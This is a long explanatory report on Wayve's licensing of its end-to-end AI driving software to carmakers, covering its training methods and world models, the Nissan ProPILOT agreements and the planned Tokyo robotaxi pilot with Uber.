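# Wayve's carmaker licensing strategy, from Nissan and Stellantis driver assistance to robotaxis with Uber

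## Wayve's driving software and why it is licensed, 2017 to 2024

Wayve is a London company that develops driving software and licenses it to carmakers. Alex Kendall and Amar Shah, machine-learning researchers at the University of Cambridge, founded the company in 2017. Shah left in 2020, and Kendall has been chief executive since. The product, the Wayve AI Driver, is built around a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on examples. It takes in a car's sensor readings and works out where the car should go next.

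Wayve's main customers are carmakers. Nissan, Stellantis and Mercedes-Benz plan to sell cars that Wayve's software drives while a person supervises. Popa (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz is putting a British AI driver into its production cars*, described the Mercedes version as driving assistance for city streets and motorways, not autonomy. The other outlet is the ride-hailing company Uber. In September 2026, Wayve (2026) announced that Uber passengers in London could ride in cars driven by its software. A trained safety operator sits in the driver's seat, monitors the software and can take over. Wayve eventually wants to remove the operator.

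### Who is driving

The engineering body SAE International rates driving automation on a scale from Level 0 to Level 5. The levels relevant to Wayve are easiest to tell apart by who watches the road, who steps in when something goes wrong, and who is legally the driver.

| | Who watches the road? | Who is the backup? | Who is legally the driver? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | The person | The person, at any moment | The person |
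| L2++ | The person, usually with hands off the wheel | The person, at any moment | The person |
| Level 4 | The system, within set conditions | The system, which reaches a safe stop by itself | Nobody in the car; national law decides which company answers for the driving |

L2++ is an unofficial industry label for Level 2 systems that handle city streets as well as motorways. The legal position is the same as for a car that only holds its lane, though a buyer may find the added capability a great advance. After a test ride near Stuttgart, Dickmann (2025), an independent engineer with more than twenty years in driver assistance, wrote in *Wayve's Embodied AI in Leonberg* that the human driver remained "legally and practically responsible" for monitoring and intervention.

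At Level 3, which lies in between, the person may look away but must take over when alerted. In 2024, Auto Express' *Hello Wayve!* reported that Mercedes-Benz was offering such a system for limited conditions in Germany, Nevada and California.

A robotaxi with a safety operator is like a Level 2 system in that a person watches the driving, serves as the backup and is responsible, whatever the developer hopes to build. The word "robotaxi" alone is therefore little guide to how far a company has got.

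### Three businesses

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, acquires cars, fits them with sensors and operates them as robotaxis with nobody in the driver's seat. By June 2026 it had 3,871 robotaxis in ten American metropolitan areas and was providing about 500,000 paid rides a week. This approach gives Waymo control over both the vehicles and the service, but it also has to pay for more vehicles, depots and staff in each new city before it collects any fares there.

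Tesla sells software in cars it builds itself. The owner buys the car and supervises its Full Self-Driving package, which is a driver-assistance system. *A Comprehensive Review of Generative Physical Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how the cars send back data from unfamiliar situations, Tesla retrains the network, and the same cars receive the improved version over the air. Tesla has also recently moved towards Waymo's business. According to The Information's *In London, Wayve Launched Its Own Robotaxi*, Tesla put a few driverless Cybercabs on the road for paying customers in Austin in September 2026, at a launch closed to the press and public.

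Wayve licenses the AI Driver directly to carmakers instead of building cars, and gives them tools to adjust the driving to a particular vehicle or brand, according to a February 2026 account by Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, a Canadian pension fund that backs the company. Kendall explained the commercial reasoning in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, an interview from autumn 2025. Carmakers build about 90 million cars a year, and he wants to supply the software for all but the couple of million made by manufacturers that develop their own autonomy, such as Tesla.

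That figure is a generous upper limit, because it includes cheap cars with no suitable computer and carmakers that will write their own software or buy someone else's. Licensing also makes Wayve dependent on carmakers in ways that Tesla and Waymo are not. The carmaker chooses the car model, the sensors, the launch date and the price, and Wayve receives driving data from customers' cars only if the contract provides for it.

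### One corner, two designs

During Dickmann's ride in December 2025, the Wayve test car came to a 90-degree left turn in an old-town street. Parked vehicles had narrowed the road to what looked like barely more than one lane, and there was an oncoming delivery van. The car slowed well in advance, kept right to leave room, and made the turn without clipping the kerb or forcing the van to brake hard. The ride is weak evidence of reliability, because it took place on a single cold, dry morning at the invitation of Wayve's vice-president for hardware. But the turn is useful for showing how two kinds of driving software differ.

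For most of the industry's history, engineers divided the job among separate modules. Hawke, E and colleagues (2021), in *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle*, gave Wayve's account of that design and its weaknesses. At the Leonberg corner, the design would work roughly as follows. The car first finds its position on a detailed map, prepared in advance, that shows the lanes and kerbs. Perception software then turns the sensor readings into a list of labelled objects, including parked cars, a van and perhaps a pedestrian. A prediction module forecasts where the van will be over the next few seconds. A behaviour planner, working largely from rules that engineers wrote, chooses whether to wait, creep forward or go. A motion planner draws the exact path, and a controller steers and brakes.

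Wayve's researchers thought most of these parts were good enough, but they objected to the middle of the chain. A forecast of the van's next move is unreliable if it is made before the car has a plan, because the van's move depends on what the car does. The planner can use only the object list, and fixed categories lose information; the researchers' example was a pedestrian walking a bicycle. The rules work only in situations an engineer foresaw. *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023), a thesis on Wayve's work, adds that the chain introduces delay, and that an error in one module spreads to the next unless each module also passes on the uncertainty in its output. The map also has to be updated as streets change.

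The modular design makes errors easier to trace, an advantage that Wayve's paper covers briefly. If the car misjudges the van, an engineer can check whether the van was on the object list.

End-to-end learning replaces most of the chain with one neural network, which engineers train to turn sensor data into a driving plan. The AI Driver handles the same corner in the following steps.

1. Sensor inputs. Dickmann's car, a Ford Mustang Mach-E, had cameras covering all directions and a radar at the front. It had no lidar, the laser device that many robotaxis use to measure distance. Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* puts the load on such a network at tens of millions of numbers, ten times a second. The network also receives a goal, such as the route to follow.

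2. Internal representation. The network condenses those readings into a much smaller set of numbers. No engineer decides that one of them should stand for "van". Training settles what to keep, according to what helps to produce good driving. Erez Dagan, Wayve's president, told Auto Express that dictating the categories in advance creates "information bottlenecks".

3. Planned path. From the representation and the goal, the network produces the motion that the car should make over the next moments. Slowing early and keeping right come out together, as one path, with no intermediate step that names the van and looks up a rule for vans.

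4. Vehicle controls. Conventional control software follows the path. Hawke and colleagues were explicit that they did not mean to attach a neural network straight to the steering and brakes, since older methods of following a path work well.

It is less clear what separate safety checks surround the network. The 2021 paper proposed simpler systems that would take control and stop the car when no clear decision existed, along with readable methods aimed at particular failures. In 2025 Kendall told Sequoia Capital that attempts to join a rule-based system to a learned one often "get the worst of both worlds". But in the same conversation he said that Wayve could not simply add data and hope that errors would vanish, and that the architecture itself had to be safe.

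Later descriptions add a little detail. IT之家's *伦敦自动驾驶公司Wayve成海外资本新宠儿* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report, mentions a step in which the software analyses the changing traffic, produces a "safety map" and selects a feasible route. In the same report, Vijay Badrinarayanan, a Wayve vice-president, argues that pre-programmed safety logic tends to fail in situations nobody predicted, whereas human drivers stay safe by becoming more cautious. Computer Weekly's *Wayve gears up with end-to-end AI for autonomous vehicles* describes a package that combines the AI Driver with a chip and active safety systems. None of these descriptions shows how independent the checks are of the network, a question Nissan would raise in public in 2026.

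The two designs have also become more alike. Waymo's driver is now a learned generative model too. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a separate onboard layer that verifies each path the model produces. Kendall has conceded that the old distinction is perhaps unfair, because every serious competitor uses deep learning somewhere. The differences he still sees are hand-built interfaces between components, detailed maps and heavier hardware. Wayve argued in a 2021 paper that the older approach had not scaled and probably would not. Waymo has since scaled considerably, but its system has also moved towards learning, so its growth doesn't clearly support either side.

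### Training: copying and trial and error

A network of this kind starts out useless, and how well it drives depends on its training. The most direct method is imitation learning, in which engineers give the network recordings of human driving and adjust it until its output matches what the human did. Training it for the Leonberg corner takes many clips of drivers easing past vans in tight streets.

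Such recordings are plentiful. Dagan argued that Wayve needs only video from cars driven by people, with no one labelling the objects, and so can train the network on hundreds of thousands of hours of driving. But no collection covers every situation, and because good drivers rarely make bad mistakes, their recordings contain few examples of how to recover from one.

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The network acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts to collect more reward in future. At the corner, the reward might be the distance the car covers before a person has to intervene. Nobody has to demonstrate the right action, but the network makes mistakes as it learns, which is a serious drawback when a real van is coming the other way.

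Wayve began with the second method. Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, fixed a single forward-facing camera to a Renault Twizy, a two-seat electric vehicle, and took it to a 250-metre stretch of private road. The network started from random settings. It received the camera image and the car's speed and steering angle, and produced a new steering angle and a target speed. An attempt ended when the safety operator took control or the car exceeded 10 km/h. While the operator drove the car back to the middle of the lane, the onboard computer spent about 25 seconds adjusting the network.

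The algorithm combined an actor, which produced the steering and speed, with a critic, which estimated how much reward would follow. Training adjusted the actor towards outputs that the critic scored highly. The aim was to maximise the expected sum of future rewards, with the reward at each later step multiplied by a further 0.9 so that the next few moments counted most. The researchers added random disturbances to the output during training so that the network would try alternatives to its current best guess and could find better ones.

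They compared two trained versions with two crude baselines. One trained version worked from raw images, and the other from compressed images that a second small network produced.

| Driving policy | Training attempts | Training time | Interventions in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random steering | none | none | 34 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | none | none | 11 |
| Trained on raw images | 35 | 37 minutes | 1 |
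| Trained on compressed images | 11 | 15 minutes | 0 |

Driving straight ahead took eleven interventions, which shows that the road did require steering. Otherwise the task was very easy, with one lane, no traffic and a walking-to-jogging pace. The experiment showed that a real car could learn to follow a lane within minutes from a camera and a person's interventions, without a map or written rules.

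The paper describes three limitations. The network had no destination. Rewarding distance might teach a car to avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as right turns in Britain. As the car improves, people intervene less often, so the training signal weakens just as the remaining mistakes become rare and important.

About a year after the Twizy, according to the 2023 thesis, Wayve turned to conditional imitation learning for city streets. The network copied human driving and also received route instructions, which gave it the destination it had lacked. Ingenia reports that with less than 40 hours of driving recorded by employees around Cambridge, the network could soon go round the block and respond correctly to traffic lights. By 2020 the test cars were in London, with safety operators on board.

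### Training in simulated video

Simulation lets a car learn by trial and error without the danger of making mistakes on the road. Wayve's simulator is a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, given what the car does. The company first put a tiny world model on the road in 2018. According to Kendall, it had 100,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), predicted a very small image of the road ahead, and served as an internal simulator for reinforcement learning.

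Its successors are the GAIA models. Hu, Russell and colleagues (2023) trained the first, *GAIA-1*, on about 420 million images from 4,700 hours of driving that Wayve recorded in London between 2019 and 2023. The method is adapted from language models, which predict the next fragment of a text. GAIA-1 divides each video frame into 576 tokens, each with one of 8,192 possible values. A network with 6.5 billion parameters predicts the next token from the earlier ones, together with any text description and the car's speed and path curvature. It repeats this 576 times to produce one frame. A second network, with 2.6 billion parameters, turns the tokens back into smooth video.

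GAIA-1 could generate stable driving video lasting minutes. It could also generate different futures from the same opening clip, and one published example resembles the Leonberg corner. Wayve's car meets a white vehicle where only one can pass. In one continuation the white vehicle reverses to give way, and in another Wayve's car slows and lets it through. The researchers also forced the simulated car to steer out of its lane, which the careful drivers in the training data had not done. The geometry in the video stayed consistent, and an oncoming vehicle swerved to avoid a collision.

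The researchers chose these examples, which show what the model can do but not how often it goes wrong. In the main quantitative result, the team accurately predicted GAIA-1's final error from models trained with less than a twentieth of the computing power, and concluded that more data and computing would bring further gains. But this error measures how well the model predicts video tokens, and the team did not test whether any car drove better as a result.

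That gap has not closed entirely. *GAIA-2* (2025) extended the method to several cameras at once and to scenes from Britain, the United States and Germany. GAIA-3, which is mainly for testing, followed in December 2025 with 15 billion parameters, twice as many as GAIA-2, and ten times the training data. Wayve says that in early studies, results in GAIA-3 were close to those on real roads, and it is working with the University of Warwick on a government-funded project to validate such models for safety evaluation (James, 2025, *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation*).

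Outside surveys reach more cautious conclusions. *World Models* (2026) lists as an open question whether realistic generated video improves a car's planning or only adds to the training data. Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* finds that no existing benchmark is adequate for judging a world model in safety-critical use.

Testing seems the more demanding use. A simulated van that looks right but brakes a little more readily than real vans might still be useful for practice, but in a safety test it would make the software look better than it is.

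The current AI Driver draws on all of this history, and its foundation is recorded driving. Kendall says Wayve retrains a large base model every month. The data come from dashcams, commercial fleets, carmakers and Wayve's own cars, and amount to at least tens of petabytes. Other software searches the data for scenes that are unusual or that the current model handles badly, and the next round of training concentrates on them. Kendall says world models recombine and magnify real driving data but do not replace them. He credits world models with some of the car's caution, such as edging forward at a blind junction until the view opens.

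### Why tolerant software suits a licensor

Carmakers mount cameras at different heights, buy chips from different suppliers, and disagree on whether a car needs radar or lidar. A company that builds its own cars can make these choices once, but a licensor has to support every customer's choices. If each choice required a separately trained network, the licensor would have to pay almost the full cost of development again for each new contract.

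Kendall's answer is to train a base model on many combinations of sensors and vehicles, then specialise it for each car's sensors and computer. In the Sequoia Capital interview, he estimated that the base model takes more than 99 percent of the cost, time and effort. If the base model cost 99 units and each adaptation cost one, ten car models would cost 109 units, compared with 1,000 for ten networks trained from scratch. Adding a tenth customer would then cost Wayve little, so most of the licence fee would be profit unless the carmaker negotiated a large discount.

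The estimate comes from the person selling the product. It covers developing the model, but not obviously the work a carmaker must still do for each vehicle, such as integrating the software, testing it and getting it approved. Dickmann thought licensing could be faster for carmakers than building everything in-house, but expected the difficulty to move to selecting data, evaluating the software offline and explaining its behaviour to European approval authorities. World models may help with part of this. GAIA-3, for example, can recreate a scene as a different vehicle's cameras would record it, so that Wayve can run comparable tests across customers' cars.

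Expanding to new countries also adds cost. A modular system needs a new map and often new rules in each one. Kendall says that when Wayve took its software from Britain to the United States, it needed hundreds of hours of local data to come within 10 percent of its best performance, and then much less data for Germany. He reports nearly uniform safety and smoothness across countries, based on the company's later tests in more than 500 cities. The software's handling of road signs, navigation and local customs has transferred less easily.

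In 2021, Hawke and colleagues listed this adaptability first among seven "grand challenges" that learned driving had yet to meet. In its current pitch, *Autonomy for any vehicle, anywhere*, Wayve says the software is compatible with any type of vehicle.

Kendall has said that carmakers need not invest in extra hardware for driver assistance because the software works with the sensors cars already have, EVMagz reported. For driverless operation, however, he recommends cameras and radar all round, a lidar at the front and a powerful computer, with the sensors costing under $2,000. The additional equipment provides redundancy, which keeps a car safe when one part fails. Software that works with cameras alone can make a car a good Level 2 car, but it cannot replace backup hardware such as a second braking system.

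### From delivery vans to carmakers

Wayve tried several routes to market before it settled on licensing. Kendall recalls that for the first few years it was really a group of researchers. A $20 million funding round in November 2019 paid for a small fleet of test cars in London. In 2021 Wayve began a year-long trial of autonomous grocery deliveries with the supermarket chain Asda. In October of that year the online grocer Ocado invested £10 million and gave Wayve access to delivery vans, all with safety operators on board. The vans supplied driving data from ordinary commercial rounds, as did those of the parcel company DPD. They were also a different shape from Wayve's cars, so they were useful practice in fitting the software to other companies' vehicles. Wayve raised a further $200 million in January 2022.

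The market for driverless cars then worsened. Ford pulled out of Argo AI, its self-driving venture, in 2022. In October 2023 a driverless robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet along a San Francisco street after a human-driven car had struck her. Cruise lost its California licences, and General Motors cut its funding by $1 billion. In a 2021 paper, Wayve had not counted money among the main obstacles to autonomous driving because capital was available, a judgement that now looked optimistic.

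But the retreat also created potential customers. When Ford explained its exit, it said that profitable autonomy at scale was a long way off and that it would not necessarily have to create the technology itself, which left an opening for companies that licensed it. Carmakers were meanwhile fitting new models with cameras, central computers and the ability to receive software updates, all of which Wayve needed and could not afford to install itself. Tesla had also rebuilt Full Self-Driving around end-to-end learning, which gave other manufacturers reason to take the method seriously and to worry about Tesla as a competitor.

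In May 2024 Wayve raised $1.05 billion. The Japanese group SoftBank led the round, and Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia also took part. Auto Express called it Europe's largest investment yet in an AI company. Kendall said at the time that Wayve would first put its software into carmakers' existing driver-assistance systems, to earn revenue, collect data and build public trust. Over-the-air updates would then increase automation until the cars could drive themselves.

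NVIDIA's *Riding the Wayve of AV 2.0, Driven by Generative AI* similarly presented the plan as an efficient upgrade from assisted driving to Level 4. A software update can improve how a car already on the road drives, but it can take that car to Level 4 only if the manufacturer fitted the necessary sensors and backup systems at the factory, years before anyone could use them.

That year Wayve also hired Dagan, who had spent two decades at Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies driver-assistance technology to carmakers. Dagan argued that selling only software gives manufacturers flexibility over when and how they release it, and on what evidence. This appeals to carmakers, but it means that they, rather than Wayve, decide when the product is ready.

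Uber first invested in Wayve in August 2024, extending the May round by an undisclosed amount. Under the agreement, which followed Kendall's sequence, Wayve would work with carmakers on driver assistance and Level 3 systems, and would develop Level 4 cars for later use on Uber's network. Uber had passengers and a booking system but did not make cars, so the plan still needed a manufacturer willing to build them. By then Wayve had tested its software in vehicles from Jaguar, Ford and the Chinese van maker Maxus, and late in 2024 it began driving in San Francisco. It ended the year with no announced contract to put the AI Driver into a production car.

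## Nissan's driver-assistance contract and Tokyo robotaxi plan, April 2025 to March 2026

The Japanese carmaker Nissan was Wayve's first customer for mass-produced cars. In April 2025 Nissan announced that the next generation of ProPILOT, its brand of driver-assistance systems, would combine the Wayve AI Driver with Nissan's own sensing technology. It planned to launch the system from fiscal 2027 (April 2027 to March 2028) (CleanTechnica, *Nissan to Launch the Next Generation of Autonomous Driving Technology*, 2025).

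| Date | Step | What it amounted to |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Nissan's announcement | A product plan with a launch window |
| September 2025 | Demonstrations in central Tokyo | A working prototype on public roads, with the launch window unchanged |
| 10 December 2025 | Definitive agreements between Nissan and Wayve | Binding contracts to put the AI Driver into mass-produced cars |
| March 2026 | Memorandum of understanding (MoU) with Uber | A statement of intent to prepare a robotaxi pilot in Tokyo |

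### From one motorway lane to city streets

The first ProPILOT, in 2016, helped the driver within a single motorway lane. ProPILOT 2.0, in 2019, added support across several lanes and, under certain conditions, hands-off driving. On the Skyline saloon, Nissan combined five cameras, five radars and 12 sonars with a high-definition 3D map. The map recorded the number of lanes, the points where they merged or split, and the junctions.

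Such a map is practical for motorways, which are few and change slowly, but it would be much harder to keep one current for every side street in Tokyo.

Nissan intends the new version to drive on ordinary streets as well. The driver enters a destination, and the car handles junctions, traffic lights, pedestrians and motorway slip roads. The prototype has no detailed map. Auto Express' *Nissan Pro Pilot self-driving tech* reported that the car gets turn-by-turn directions and speed limits from the mapping company Mapbox and uses a camera to detect road signs. Tetsuya Iijima, who leads Nissan's work on automated driving, said production cars would also pull out of parking spaces automatically, according to The Drive's *Nissan Says Its Next-Gen ProPilot Is As Good as a Human Driver*.

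Drivers using the system remain legally responsible for how the car drives. Nissan (2025) classed the system as Level 2 in its release on the Tokyo demonstrations, and Iijima said the company would advertise it as L2++. Iijima told The Drive that owners will be able to set the car to exceed the speed limit by up to 10 mph. Nissan warned that the system would not work in all weather, traffic or road conditions, but it has not yet specified the limits for customers.

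### How Wayve and Nissan divide the work

Wayve supplies the driving model, which Nissan says works from camera images. Nissan integrates the system into the vehicle and handles the software that makes the car steer, brake and accelerate. It also contributes Ground Truth Perception, a sensing technology whose key component is lidar.

Ground Truth Perception predates the partnership, and Nissan first presented it as a way to avoid collisions. The system combines lidar, radar and camera readings to measure the shape and distance of objects and the layout of the surroundings. It then estimates whether a collision is likely and, if so, automatically manoeuvres to avoid it. It can also detect slow traffic or an obstacle far ahead and change lanes in good time. Nissan worked with the American company Luminar on the lidar and with the simulation company Applied Intuition on testing.

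For the Tokyo demonstrations Nissan fitted prototypes of its electric Ariya SUV with 11 cameras, five radars and one lidar.

Iijima called the camera "the core sensor" for the Wayve model. Together the cameras cover every direction, and one behind the windscreen mirror also feeds a dashboard display, where a blue arrow marks the planned path. Iijima was once confused when the car did not move; it had detected a cyclist overtaking in his blind spot.

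Iijima described the roof-mounted lidar as "our insurance". Iijima told Auto Express that cameras can see only about 50 metres ahead on an unlit American interstate, while the lidar picks up small hazards at 150 metres and large ones at 300. At 70 mph a car covers 50 metres in 1.6 seconds and 150 metres in nearly five. The British Highway Code allows 75 metres for braking alone from that speed, so a car that relied on its cameras would hit a stationary object on a dark motorway unless it could steer round it.

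Auto Express reported that the prototype's corner radars are there to satisfy regulations and measure distances when parking, and that the system does not depend on them. Radar's role may grow, because Iijima also said a car meant for high speeds at night needs radar as well as lidar. Nissan had not settled the final set of sensors when he spoke.

He had ruled out relying on cameras alone, though ("never only camera"). Nissan, Wayve's first large customer, wanted its system to work at motorway speeds in the dark and concluded that this required a lidar, which adds to the price of every car. Kendall's claim that driver assistance needs no extra hardware may still be true for a basic product. Kendall's position also allows for Nissan's choice, since he said in AFP's *Nissan to deploy tech from AI self-driving startup Wayve* (2025) that Wayve would work with whatever hardware made sense for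 Nissan's business.

The companies have not explained what happens when the two technologies conflict. Suppose a ladder has fallen onto a dark motorway, and only the lidar has detected it. If the lidar readings go into Wayve's network, the network could plan a smooth lane change well in advance, but a fault in the network could also stop the car from reacting to the ladder. Nissan's collision avoidance could instead run separately and override the network when it predicts a crash. That would catch some of the network's mistakes, but the system might also brake hard just as the network was steering safely round the ladder.

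Nissan's September release fits the second design slightly better, since it describes the AI Driver as working from camera images and the lidar as part of Ground Truth Perception. The December announcement, which describes Wayve's software combined with cameras, radar and lidar, fits the first better. The final product may well mix the two designs.

### What the Tokyo rides showed

Nissan began its demonstrations in September 2025. AP News reported in *Japanese automaker Nissan is developing vehicles with self-driving technology* (2025) that a prototype braked for red lights, pedestrians and other cars at junctions in the city centre. In November, Kendall and Nissan's chief executive, Ivan Espinosa, took a test drive together in Yokohama, and Nissan (2025) published a film of it. The most detailed accounts come from motoring journalists who rode with Iijima in 2026.

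None of these journalists saw Iijima take over. The Drive's reporter rode for 40 minutes on city streets and motorways. On one two-way street, roadworks had closed half the road, and a worker with a lit wand held the car back to let oncoming traffic through. The car waited until she waved it on, then drove past a cement lorry that was reversing into the closed half. This was impressive driving because the worker's signals mattered more than the road markings and Nissan had not staged the scene.

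What Car?'s *Tackling Tokyo in a self-driving car* described a similar trip through the Shimbashi shopping district, past unloading lorries and taxis that stopped with little warning. The reporter found the car calm but sometimes less assertive than a human driver. Iijima replied that production versions would learn the owner's driving style, and they will probably have three selectable modes.

Auto Express had a few more reservations after a 15-kilometre ride. The car occasionally braked too heavily. Near the end, a small Mazda drifted towards it and touched the centre line, and the Ariya did not react. The reporter could not tell whether the system had classified the Mazda as harmless or failed to detect it, and gave the system the benefit of the doubt. Engineers would need the recorded data to find out, and with an end-to-end network even that might not be enough.

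The rides also took place on streets where the car had already practiced. It had made about 30 runs through Ginza beforehand, and more than 100 by the time Auto Express rode in it. Edmunds described a preselected route. Nissan had also programmed a boundary that the car could not leave, which Iijima attributed to regulation rather than a technical limit. The rides are therefore much better evidence of how the software handles unexpected events on familiar streets than of how it would drive in an unfamiliar town.

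They are weak evidence of safety. A system that needed a person to intervene once every 1,000 kilometres on average would still complete about 98 or 99 of every 100 15-kilometre rides without help. It would be pleasant to use with a driver supervising, but dangerous as a driverless taxi.

Iijima said the hardest problem in the preparation had been Japanese traffic signs, because most of the base model's training data came from London. This account from a customer agrees with Kendall's description of which skills transfer badly to a new country.

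### What the December 2025 contracts commit the companies to

On 10 December 2025 Nissan and Wayve signed definitive agreements to integrate Wayve's AI Driver into the next-generation ProPILOT series for mass-produced cars. The system will be available across "a broad range of Nissan vehicles" (Nissan Insider, *Nissan and Wayve sign agreements to deliver next-generation driver assistance technology*, 2025), from small cars to luxury models (Jiji Press, *Nissan's Next Driver Assist to Be Available across Lineup*, 2025). The first of these cars will go on sale in Japan in fiscal 2027. North America and other markets will follow, but no dates have been given.

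The companies agreed to integrate the software, but Nissan only "plans" to launch the first model in fiscal 2027 and "aims" to deliver the system to markets abroad. The contracts are private, so outsiders cannot tell what Nissan would owe Wayve if it launched late or fitted the system to just a few models.

The first Nissan with Wayve's software will be the new Elgrand, a large people carrier. Just Auto reported in April 2026 that Nissan planned to add the software by March 2028, the last month of the fiscal year, while Edmunds gave the middle of 2028 as the latest date. According to Just Auto, the Elgrand will go on sale before then with the original ProPILOT as standard and ProPILOT 2.0 as an option, so the first buyers will not get Wayve's software. Nissan has not offered them a later upgrade, which might be difficult if the early cars lack the additional cameras and the lidar.

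Several commercial terms are missing from the public record:

- Price. Neither company has disclosed what Nissan pays, or whether it pays for each car, for development work or for both. Nissan had not decided what to charge customers either. Iijima told The Drive that it should be a "reasonable price", since the company wants mass adoption.
- Volume. The commitment covers a range of vehicle types, with no published minimum number of cars. Nissan could offer the system on many models and still sell few of them with it.
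- Data rights. The companies expect both Nissan and Wayve to learn from mass-produced cars in real conditions. They have not said which recordings leave the car, who owns them, or whether Wayve may use them to improve the software it sells to Nissan's competitors.

The last of these matters most for Wayve's plan, because Kendall's sequence depends on customers' cars supplying data for later automation. If Wayve can use recordings from Nissan's cars only to improve Nissan's product, each new carmaker brings in revenue but does much less to improve the shared base model.

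On the day of the signing, Kendall said the partnership was "not exclusive". Wayve was therefore free to sell to other carmakers, and later did. The contracts might still contain narrower restrictions, such as a head start for Nissan in Japan, but neither company has mentioned any.

### Why a struggling carmaker would buy it

Nissan was closing plants and cutting jobs when it signed up for this expensive new technology. Jiji Press reported that the company hoped the new ProPILOT would make its cars more appealing and help turn around sluggish sales.

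One is speed. Espinosa said at the signing that AI was advancing faster than the car industry had expected. Nissan had plenty of experience of its own. Iijima's team began field tests in San Francisco, Los Angeles, London and Tokyo in 2013. In a separate programme, Nissan has tested Serena minivans in Yokohama with one person watching from a remote control room and another in the front passenger seat ready to take over (Value the Markets, *Japan's Nissan tests driverless vehicles in city streets*). But its work had moved slowly. Nissan once aimed to finish developing Ground Truth Perception by the mid-2020s and to fit it to virtually every new model by fiscal 2030. The project with Wayve was less than two years old when What Car? rode in the prototype.

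Cost is probably another reason for Nissan to license the software. A carmaker that writes its own driving software pays for the engineers, computers and test cars whether or not its cars sell. Suppose the software costs $1 billion to develop. That is $500 per car if the company sells two million cars, but $1,000 if it sells half as many. A company with falling sales should want to avoid that risk. Licensing lets Nissan share the development cost with Wayve's other customers and investors, and if Nissan pays per car, it pays less when sales fall.

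Nissan still has to pay for much of the rest, including sensors, integration and testing. It also needs cars with fast central computers and software that it can update after sale. Nissan's *Intelligence* sets out a plan to introduce such a platform in fiscal 2026. Because the deal is not exclusive, Toyota or Honda could in principle buy similar software from Wayve, so any advantage over rivals may be brief. Nissan's best hope of standing out may be to launch early and charge less, which is difficult for a company short of money.

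By spring 2026 Nissan had made the technology central to its recovery. It invested in Wayve in February, Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan reported. In April it published a long-term plan to cut its range from 56 models to 45 and put AI-based automated driving into 90 percent of its future models, according to Jiji Press' *Nissan to Equip 90 Pct of Vehicles with AI for Automated Driving* (2026). Ninety percent of 45 models would be about 40. The target does not count Wayve licences, though, and the equipped models could make up much less than 90 percent of the cars Nissan sells.

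The arrangement is also risky for Wayve. Nissan gives it a factory-built product and access to most of the world's car markets. But Wayve's first big source of licence income and customer data depends on a shrinking carmaker, and Wayve can make Nissan's cars more popular only through the quality of its software.

### The LEAF robotaxi

In March 2026, Wayve, Uber and Nissan announced a memorandum of understanding to develop robotaxis. They planned a pilot in Tokyo by late 2026, in which people could book a ride in an electric Nissan LEAF through the Uber app. A safety operator would be in the car during the first phase. The agreement was Uber's first autonomous-vehicle partnership in Japan and part of a wider plan with Wayve for more than ten cities. Wayve had been testing in Japan since early 2025.

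The MoU was much less firm than the December contracts. The pilot depended on discussions with the Japanese authorities, and the companies didn't announce the number of cars or a date for removing the operator. Uber needed a licensed Japanese taxi company and was still choosing one. By August it had picked Hinomaru Kotsu, according to the OECD's *Uber and Hinomaru Kotsu Partner for Tokyo Robotaxi Pilot Using AI Technology* (2026). AutoTechInsight's *Uber Japan signs Hinomaru Kotsu for Tokyo robo-taxi pilot* reported that Hinomaru Kotsu will manage the fleet.

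In the Tokyo plan, four companies share the work that Waymo does alone. Nissan builds the car, Wayve supplies the driving software, Uber finds the passengers and Hinomaru Kotsu runs the fleet. Wayve avoids the cost of depots and staff but must share the fare with more companies. The March announcement did not cover how the companies would divide the fares or who would pay after a crash.

Wayve and Nissan exhibited the prototype at an Nvidia conference later that month. Wayve (2026) described it as a LEAF built on Hyperion, Nvidia's reference design for Level 4 vehicles. A reference design is a set of computers and sensors known to work together, so a carmaker can start from it instead of choosing and connecting every part itself. Hyperion is also open to Nissan's competitors, and Nvidia listed the Chinese carmakers BYD and Geely alongside Nissan as developing Level 4 vehicles on it.

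The LEAF has cameras covering all directions, imaging radar around the car and to the front, and a forward-facing lidar. It can also carry extra long-range sensors for collecting data and checking the system during development. Two Nvidia Thor processors run the software.

The robotaxi's most important addition to the LEAF is redundancy. If the brakes fail in a private car, the driver notices and reaches for the parking brake. With nobody in the driver's seat, the car has to detect the fault and stop with a second braking system, which needs its own power supply and a working computer to control it. Autocar's *Leaf it alone* compared this to the duplicate controls in aircraft and called it the major difference between the robotaxi and the LEAF in showrooms.

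Wayve said Nissan "is developing" a vehicle with fully redundant systems, so the March exhibit is not evidence that the work was complete. Wayve said the two processors provide the computing power needed to run advanced models in real time. It did not say whether one could bring the car to a safe stop if the other failed, so the second processor may not be a backup.

| | Next-generation ProPILOT | LEAF robotaxi |
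|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Definitive agreements | MoU |
| Driving software | Wayve AI Driver | Wayve AI Driver |
| Vehicle | Elgrand first; Ariya for the prototypes | LEAF |
| Sensors | Cameras, radar and lidar, with the final set undecided in 2026 | All-round cameras, surround and forward radar, forward lidar |
| Nissan's Ground Truth Perception | Yes | Not mentioned in Wayve's description |
| Computer | Not named in the 2025 announcements | Two Thor processors in the Hyperion design |
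| Backup when something fails | The driver | The safety operator at first; duplicate systems in development |
| Who runs the car | Its owner | A licensed taxi company, through Uber |

Nissan's driver-assistance system and the robotaxi both use the AI Driver and similar types of sensor, and both draw on experience of fitting Wayve's software to Nissan's vehicles. Wayve said the robotaxi builds on this collaboration. It has not said whether both will run the same version of the software, or how much of the testing for one will count towards the other.

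They differ in most of what a car needs to drive with nobody responsible inside, which limits one of Iijima's claims about the Ariya. When Auto Express asked whether the car was close to Level 4, he answered, "It's Level 4 capable, but Level 2!" He regards the levels as regulatory terms and told The Drive that the car is Level 2 because of liability and because some countries lack a legal framework. Auto Express supported him by citing Audi, which built a Level 3 motorway system into its 2017 A8 and then gave up trying to get it approved.

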